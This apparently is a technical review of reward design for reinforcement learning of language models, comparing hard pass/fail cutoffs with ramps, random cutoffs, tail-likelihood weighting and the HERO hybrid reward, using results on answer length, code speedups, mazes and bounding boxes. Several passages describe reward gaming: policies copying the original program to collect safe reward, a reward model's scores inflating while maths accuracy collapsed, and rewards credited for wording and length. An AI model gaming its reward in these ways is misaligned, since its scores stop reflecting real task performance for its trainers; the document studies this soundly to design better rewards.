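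| Limit in training | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 5,560 | 15,484 |
| 4,000 | 2,709 | 8,301 |
| 3,000 | 2,557 | 7,968 |
| 2,000 | 2,356 | 7,574 |

These averages don't follow the limit closely. Halving the limit from 4,000 to 2,000 shortened the answers by only 13% on the easier test and 9% on the harder one. The average on MATH-500 was well below the limit of 4,000 but above the limit of 2,000.

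An average can hide a cluster, though, because many answers of 1,900 tokens and a few of 10,000 would give a similar figure. The lengths also depend on which version of each model Hou and colleagues reported. They chose the one with the shortest answers among those that had lost no more than a tenth of their accuracy on older AIME problems. Training would not necessarily have settled at that version.

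The paper interprets the long answers on AIME as a sign that the model can still reason deeply about hard problems. The answers could also have stayed long for lack of a training signal, because a problem on which all 16 attempts fail or run past the limit does not train the model to write shorter answers.

The final limit also doesn't determine response length on its own. When training lowered the limit in stages from 4,000 to 3,000 and then 2,000, the average response on AIME fell to 5,631 tokens, compared with 7,574 when the limit was 2,000 from the start. The staged version had more rounds of training, which may account for some of the difference.

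*L1* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2025) plots histograms of answer length for models trained to hit a target. Each prompt included a requested length, and the reward fell by 0.0003 for every token above or below it. At four requested lengths from 512 to 3,600 tokens, the answers usually cluster around the request. Because the reward directly encouraged this clustering, it is little evidence about the effects of hard limits.

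On maths problems, the average answer length was within about 3% of the requested length, but the root-mean-square error of individual answers was 18%. If we treat that error as the spread, a policy would have to aim at about 1,570 tokens to stay within a hard limit of 2,048 tokens 95% of the time. Another 500 training steps reduced the error to 10%, which would allow the policy to aim at about 1,760. The extra precision seems to have slightly lowered accuracy on long answers.

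A second version, L1-Max, treats the requested length as a maximum. A correct answer exactly at the maximum earns 0.5, and shorter ones earn more, up to 1. L1-Max often did better than the first version with as little as half the tokens, so it did not tend to use the full length allowed. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes training with both rewards, about 300 steps with the first and 100 with the second. Hou and colleagues used GRPO successfully with a hard limit, so Aggarwal and Welleck's claim that GRPO needs a gradual penalty here to get a gradient is too strong.

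### A retreat from the edge in code optimisation

Policies can also settle where the risk of failing is lowest. In the code-speed experiment of Ramasubramanian and colleagues, a 1.7-billion-parameter model had to rewrite slow but correct C++ programs to run faster. A rewrite earned 0 if it failed any test and otherwise earned its speedup, so a program twice as fast earned 2 and an exact copy earned 1.

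Before training, 74.4% of the model's programs were wrong, 23.5% were correct but no faster, and 2.1% were both correct and faster. GRPO and RLOO, with 16 attempts per program, raised the share of correct programs above 98% by copying the original programs. The average reward settled just below 1, and the published examples match the original program character for character. With 1,024 attempts at each of 878 unseen problems, the best attempt per problem had an average speedup of only 0.98 for GRPO and 0.96 for RLOO.

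Copying was a sensible choice given what the model could do at the start. If all the wrong programs came from real attempts at a faster version, those attempts succeeded only 2.7% of the time. Successful attempts would then have needed an average speedup of about 36x for rewriting to match the reward for copying. As training made rewrites rarer, the model had fewer chances to improve at them.

Copying doesn't maximise average reward, although Ramasubramanian and colleagues conclude that methods that maximise it end up with an easy, suboptimal solution. Their own update rule, which gives extra weight to rare high scores, reached a higher average reward, 2.92, in the same number of steps while producing more incorrect programs. GRPO and RLOO therefore failed because of how they learned, since they missed a policy that scored better on their own objective.

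The requirement to pass every test created the risk, but a second cutoff, on speed, could have removed the safe option of copying the original program. A pass/fail reward for correct programs at least 1.5 times as fast as the original would have given a copy no reward. At most 2.1% of the untrained model's programs could have earned this reward, so successes would have been scarce at first. Even if all the problems were equally hard, no more than 29% of groups of 16 would have contained a rewarded program.

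## Replacing the single hard cutoff

Moving the cutoff still leaves a point on the scale where the reward jumps from 0 to 1. Other methods make the jump gradual, spread it over many cutoffs, or keep it and add smaller reward differences on either side. Each method removes different boundary effects and has its own drawbacks.

### A ramp around the bar

The DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated robot tasks released in 2018, builds its rewards largely from a *tolerance function*. The function returns 1 when a measurement lies inside a target range and falls off smoothly outside it. The designer chooses a margin, m, and in the default bell-shaped version a measurement at distance d outside the range earns

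0.1^((d/m)²),

which is 0.1 at the margin itself. With a margin of zero, the function is an ordinary pass/fail reward.

In the 100-pixel sliding box example, with a target range of IoU 0.5 or more and a margin of 0.2, boxes shifted by 34, 40, 50 and 60 pixels earn 0.997, 0.75, 0.20 and 0.03. A hard cutoff would give them all 0. The model can now learn from differences within a group of failed boxes, and a one-pixel annotation error at the threshold changes the reward by 0.003.

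The bell shape is almost flat near the bar, though, so a policy gains very little from the last few pixels. A straight ramp from 0.3 to 0.5 keeps the same slope all the way up and gives the 34-pixel box a reward of 0.96. It also limits the effect of measurement noise, turning noise of 0.02 in the score into a spread of at most 0.1 in the reward, compared with 0.5 for an attempt exactly at a hard cutoff. A wider ramp would reduce this spread further but would also give failures more reward.

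Neither shape rewards improvement above the pass mark. A designer can fix this by putting the top of the ramp above the real pass mark, say at an IoU of 0.8, but this shrinks the difference in reward between failing and passing. The Control Suite is a benchmark for learning algorithms, so it doesn't show how much the margins help.

There is a test of a ramp for answer lengths. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, trained a 32-billion-parameter model on maths problems with a limit of 20,480 tokens. They were concerned that sound reasoning would be punished just for running past the limit. Their gradual penalty for an answer of L tokens is

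- 0 if L is at most 16,384;
- (16,384 − L)/4,096 if L is between 16,384 and 20,480;
- −1 if L is greater.

The ramp adds a length penalty to a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. A correct answer of 18,432 tokens therefore earns 0.5, and one that finishes just inside the limit earns about 0. If an answer that the limit cuts off counts as wrong, it earns −2. The drop at the limit is still 2, the same as without the ramp, but the ramp also rewards shortening answers before they reach the limit.

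Yu and colleagues added their changes to GRPO one at a time and measured the average score on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems. Ignoring truncated answers in the update raised the score from 30 to 36, changing the limits on each update raised it to 38, and the gradual penalty raised it to 41. Two later changes took it to 50. The penalty's gain of 3 points, about one extra problem out of 30, was half the gain from ignoring truncated answers. Because the gradual penalty was added when truncated answers were already being ignored, these results don't compare it directly with a hard penalty.

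### A cutoff drawn at random

Drawing a hard cutoff uniformly between 0.3 and 0.5 gives the same average reward as a straight ramp from 0.3 to 0.5. If the range is widened to 0 to 1, the average reward is the score itself, as in the averaging identity from the mathematical analysis. An attempt that scores 0.79 then passes 79% of the time, and one that scores 0.81 passes 81%. On average, attempts that would narrowly miss a fixed cutoff get partial credit, and those that would barely pass it can still earn more by scoring higher.

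Random cutoffs add variance to the reward. At a score near 0.8, a single pass-or-fail verdict has a standard deviation of 0.4, twenty times the difference between the two attempts. If each attempt gets its own cutoff, the better one passes while the other fails 17% of the time, and the reverse happens 15% of the time. Each attempt would need about 3,200 verdicts for the gap between their pass rates to be twice its standard error.

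Using one random cutoff for the whole group is much better, because the worse attempt can then never pass while the better one fails. The cutoff falls between the two attempts 2% of the time and gives them the same reward otherwise, so about 200 draws are enough. However, dividing by the group's standard deviation would make the average inexact, because it gives some cutoffs more weight than others.

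Random cutoffs are most useful for methods that need a yes-or-no label, such as the success conditioning that Russo analyses, where the policy imitates the attempts that passed. His faithful labels are equivalent to using a uniform random cutoff, because an attempt with score Y gets the label "success" with probability Y. He draws each label once and keeps it.

He proves that exact imitation of successes never lowers the success rate. With a fixed cutoff, this guarantee covers only the pass rate. With faithful labels, the success rate equals the mean score, so the mean score can't fall either.

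The same distinction affects a diagnostic that Russo proposes. For one round of imitation, the distance the policy moves, measured by the χ² divergence, equals its relative first-order improvement. A team can calculate this distance from the two policies' probabilities without collecting new attempts. But under a fixed cutoff, it measures improvement in the pass rate. In his example with 100 arms, the cutoff of 0.98 moves the policy about 23 times as far as faithful labels do, but makes its mean score worse.

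Russo introduces the labels for analysis and reports no training runs with them. There is little reason to use them with a policy gradient, since the raw score has the same average without the added noise.

### All cutoffs at once

The tail-likelihood method of Ramasubramanian and colleagues uses every cutoff, but gives more weight to those the policy rarely reaches. It maximises

J = ∫₀¹ log P(s > c) dc.

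Without the logarithm, this would be the mean score. The logarithm makes doubling the chance of passing a strict cutoff, from 1% to 2%, count as much as doubling the chance of passing an easy one, from 40% to 80%.

They explain the formula as an audit in which the policy makes a fresh attempt at each of many evenly spaced cutoffs and passes only if every attempt clears its own cutoff. The logarithm of the chance of passing, divided by the number of cutoffs, approaches J as the cutoffs get closer together. One excellent attempt isn't enough to pass, because each attempt counts at only one cutoff.

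In training, each cutoff has one unit of credit, which the attempts scoring above it share equally. An attempt's weight is its total credit from all the cutoffs below its score. With the scores sorted from lowest to highest, and starting from zero, each attempt's weight is the previous attempt's weight plus an increment. The increment is the gap between the two scores divided by the number of attempts at or above the higher score.

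The table lists four attempts and the update each would receive after subtracting the group's mean. The last two columns use the raw score and a hard cutoff of 0.55, without dividing by the standard deviation.

| Score | Added credit | Weight | Tail-likelihood update | Raw-score update | Pass/fail update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 / 4 = 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.175 | −0.35 | −0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 / 3 = 0.10 | 0.15 | −0.075 | −0.05 | −0.5 |
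| 0.6 | 0.1 / 2 = 0.05 | 0.20 | −0.025 | +0.05 | +0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 / 1 = 0.30 | 0.50 | +0.275 | +0.35 | +0.5 |

The hard cutoff gives the attempts at 0.6 and 0.9 the same reward, and gives those at 0.2 and 0.5 the same lower reward. The tail-likelihood weights keep all four in order and change by at most 0.01 when a score changes by 0.01, so no boundary magnifies noise. The attempt at 0.6 receives a small push downwards even though it beats the group's average of 0.55, because the attempt at 0.9 gets most of the credit.

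Larger groups make the gradient estimate less noisy, as in most policy gradient methods, but here they also change what the method optimises by shifting the emphasis towards stricter cutoffs. In a group of 16 with the mean subtracted, a cutoff that 1% of attempts exceed has a weight of 14, while one that half of them exceed has a weight of 2. As the group size approaches infinity, the update becomes the sum, over every k, of the gradient of the expected best score among k attempts, weighted by 1/k. The method therefore suits settings where a user can draw several attempts and keep the best.

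The method has no setting for which cutoffs matter most, but a designer can emphasize some of them by stretching the score in that region before training. Ramasubramanian and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to weighting those cutoffs more heavily. If values around 0.8 matter most, the designer can make the score rise more steeply there, as a ramp would.

The emphasis on rare high scores has a drawback, because false high scores are often rare too. Suppose 15 of 16 attempts score 0.5 and one scores 1. That attempt gets an update of +0.47 under either tail-likelihood or the raw score. If eight attempts score 1 instead, each gets +0.25 with the raw score but only +0.03 with tail-likelihood. A lone high score thus counts 15 times as much as one of eight under tail-likelihood, but only about twice as much under the raw score. If a policy occasionally finds a way to fool the scorer, tail-likelihood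 would quickly reinforce it.

### Tests of the tail-likelihood method

The ImageNet box experiment is the most complete test. The network chooses from a finite set of boxes, so Ramasubramanian and colleagues could both calculate J exactly and estimate it from attempts. The network trained on the exact objective put more boxes above IoU thresholds of 0.5 and 0.75 than one trained directly on the true coordinates with a standard combination of two error measures, and its mean IoU was similar. This is a strong result for a training signal that only measures how good a box is, though a real run would have to estimate the objective.

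The estimate from 1,024 attempts per image came close to the exact version. With 16 attempts, the method beat GRPO with 1,024 on the share of boxes with an IoU above 0.5, mean IoU, and best IoU in 1,024 attempts. It also beat RLOO on all three measures. All three methods used the raw IoU as their reward, so the gap comes from how they convert scores into updates.

In the maze experiment, a language model reads a 17-by-17 maze as text and writes out a path. A shortest path to the goal earns 1, a longer successful path earns less, and a path that ends short of the goal earns partial credit for getting closer. The researchers varied the amount of imitation training to produce starting policies whose rates of finding a shortest path ranged from about 1% down to 0.01%. They then trained each policy with 16 attempts per maze.

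All three methods did about equally well when the starting policy found shortest paths often enough. As its rate of finding them fell, GRPO and RLOO no longer learned reliably, while tail-likelihood training still worked. At a starting rate of 0.01%, only about one group in 625 contains a shortest path, so a pass/fail reward for shortest paths would have given almost no signal.

GRPO and RLOO often failed even with the same partial credit. Replacing a cutoff with a graded score separates better failures from worse ones, but the policy may still learn to earn moderate scores and lose the rarer behaviour it needs for a full pass. The maze results suggest that how the update weights high scores matters as much as whether the reward is graded.

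Tail-likelihood training helps less when a policy can already do the task and the user takes only one attempt. On the screen-clicking task, it hit the target about as often as RLOO with one click. With more attempts, it matched RLOO's 1,024-attempt success rate in 8 attempts for a 3-billion-parameter model and 4 for a 7-billion-parameter one. On the code-speed task, GRPO and RLOO learned to copy the original program, while the best of 1,024 rewrites from tail-likelihood training was on average 7.7 times as fast as the original. The user would need to run and time all those rewrites to find the best one.

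### Pass or fail first, then quality

A designer may want partial credit without letting a polished failure earn more than a plain success. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, propose a reward called HERO that combines an exact answer checker with a *reward model*, a network trained to score how good an answer looks. The checker sorts the attempts into passes and failures. Within each class, HERO rescales the reward model's scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1. Calling the rescaled score q, the reward is

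- −α + 2αq for a failure;
- (1 − β) + 2βq for a pass.

With α and β at 0.05, failures receive rewards between −0.05 and 0.05, and passes receive rewards between 0.95 and 1.05. The best failure scores higher than the worst one but lower than any pass. Failures always score below passes when α + β is below 1. The paper's definition allows values up to 1 for each, which would let the two ranges overlap, but its experiments use values no higher than 0.2.

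The same formula could use IoU in place of a reward model. The sliding boxes at 33 and 34 pixels would then earn 0.95 and 0.05. Rewards would vary among failures and among passes, but 90% of the jump at the cutoff would remain, along with most of its sensitivity to noise. HERO therefore restores distinctions within each class but does little about wrong verdicts. A correct answer that the checker wrongly rejects can earn at most the highest reward available to a failure.

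Tao and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 2,000 maths problems, with eight attempts per problem. The table gives its average accuracy on four test sets whose answers a program can check, then on two whose answers a language model must judge. Before this training, the averages were 48.2 and 47.1.

| Training problems | Checker alone | Reward model alone | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | 58.3 / 57.1 | 56.4 / 54.6 | 62.0 / 66.3 |
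| Hard to check | 47.4 / 54.2 | 55.1 / 53.7 | 56.8 / 56.5 |
| Half of each | 56.1 / 58.9 | 55.1 / 54.0 | 58.8 / 64.1 |

HERO scores highest throughout, and it had the best averages on a second model with 8 billion parameters. Its lead over the reward model is smallest on the hard-to-check problems, where the checker rarely passes any answer. The researchers chose those problems because a generated answer had failed the check, so some may simply have been too difficult for the model that answered them.

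Giving graded scores only to failures raised accuracy more than giving them only to passes, and grading both raised it most. On the easily checked tests, accuracy was 59.4 with neither class graded, 60.3 with only passes graded, 61.4 with only failures graded, and 62.0 with both graded. On a set of 250 hard-to-check problems, the corresponding figures were 62.2, 65.2, 68.4 and 73.2. Each of these four figures has a sampling error of almost 3 points, so the ranking is more believable than the exact gaps. The ranking fits the idea that near-misses carry useful information when most attempts fail.

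The bounded range protects the checker's verdict only in groups that contain both passes and failures. If all eight attempts fail and GRPO divides by their standard deviation, α cancels out. A range of 0.1 then produces updates as large as a range of 1, and the reward model alone determines their direction. Small formatting rewards had the same effect in the *OPERA* experiment. Stretching the scores within each class makes this worse because two failures with nearly equal scores can end up at opposite ends of the range.

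HERO also multiplies every reward for a problem by a weight that is larger when the reward model's scores vary more. GRPO's division would cancel this weight too, because the weight is the same for the whole group. Tao and colleagues nevertheless report a gain from 60.8 to 62.0 on the easily checked tests. They may have applied the weight to the advantages instead of the rewards, as their name for the step suggests, or left out the division.

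### Why simple blending did worse

Adding the checker's verdict and the reward model's score in fixed proportions is simpler than HERO. Tao and colleagues say that this destabilises training, but they support the claim with final accuracies, which are better evidence of poor performance than of instability.

| Weight on the checker | Easy-to-check tests | 250 hard-to-check problems |
|---|---|---|
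| 0.1 | 57.6 | 60.2 |
| 0.5 | 58.7 | 61.4 |
| 0.9 | 55.9 | 60.4 |
| Checker alone | 58.3 | 61.0 |
| HERO | 62.0 | 73.2 |

The best blend of the checker and the reward model does about as well as the checker alone, probably because blending can rank failures above passes. With equal weights on the raw scores, a wrong answer gets a higher reward than a right one whenever the reward model scores it more than 1 point higher. In a test on 750 answers to hard-to-check problems, 18% of the wrong answers scored at least 7, and 16% of the correct ones scored below 3.

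The balance in a fixed blend can also shift during training. When the reward model was the only reward and the problems were hard to check, its average score rose from below 5 to above 30 within 100 steps. If scores rise like this in a blend, the single point for a correct answer matters less. HERO avoids this by rescaling the scores in every group.

This explanation doesn't fit all the results. The run with a weight of 0.9 on the checker should have been least affected by the reward model's mistakes, yet it scored worst on the easy-to-check tests. Without repeat runs, we can't tell whether that is a real effect.

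### When to keep the hard cutoff

In tasks with a true pass mark, such as contest subtasks, outcomes below the mark have no value, but a ramp rewards them anyway. Partial credit may still help a policy learn these tasks, but the designer should check the final policy against the true pass mark.

A hard cutoff also works well when the policy already passes sometimes, because a graded score then adds less. In code generation, rewarding the share of tests passed gave much more signal than rewarding only solutions that passed every test, but it often produced no lasting gain.

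The clearest reason to keep a hard cutoff is that the policy can sometimes raise a graded score without doing the task. In the run where the reward model's average score passed 30, accuracy on a standard maths test fell from about 75% to below 20% within 50 steps and then to almost zero. Training with the same reward model stayed stable on problems with easily checked answers, so the danger depends on the problems as well as the reward model.

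A hand-made score can have the same weakness. Sahoo (2025), in *The Good, The Bad, and The Hybrid*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on school maths problems with four different rewards. A reward for exact answers, plus a small formatting bonus, led to 40% accuracy. A graded reward led to 28%, and two schedules that shifted gradually between them each led to 33%. The graded reward gave credit for numerically close answers, fluent text, long reasoning and step-by-step wording. An answer that is 10% off doesn't mean the reasoning was nearly right, and a model can add the word "first" without reasoning any better.

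This evidence is weak because each reward had only one run of 200 steps, and the test had only 100 problems, which makes the 12-point gap a little under two standard errors. The results also don't support the abstract's claim that the mixed schedules improved convergence speed and stability over both alternatives. The purely graded reward had the highest stability score and reached its best accuracy as early as the mixtures did.

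When a policy starts to exploit a reward with several parts, Verma recommends making the reward depend on correctness. He also advises trying the reward on hand-made examples, including near-misses, which takes almost no effort whichever reward a designer picks. For the box task, five examples expose most of the differences. The ramp in this table is linear from 0.3 to 0.5, and the last two columns treat the five boxes as one group, with α and β at 0.05.

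| Hand-made box | IoU | Hard cutoff | Ramp | Tail-likelihood weight | Pass/fail with graded classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted 5 pixels | 0.905 | 1 | 1 | 0.54 | 1.05 |
| Shifted 33 pixels | 0.504 | 1 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.95 |
| Shifted 34 pixels | 0.493 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Encloses the object, three times its area | 0.333 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Shifted 90 pixels | 0.053 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | −0.05 |

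A designer who needs tight boxes would reject the ramp based on the first two rows. One who only needs the object located at an IoU of 0.5 might object to the tail-likelihood weights, which give the 5-pixel box almost four times the reward of the 33-pixel box. The oversized box is worth checking separately, because a policy can produce it without locating the object precisely. Another useful check is to have two people draw the true box independently, then score the 33-pixel and 34-pixel examples against both versions. If the order of their rewards changes, the annotations are not precise enough to support the cutoff.
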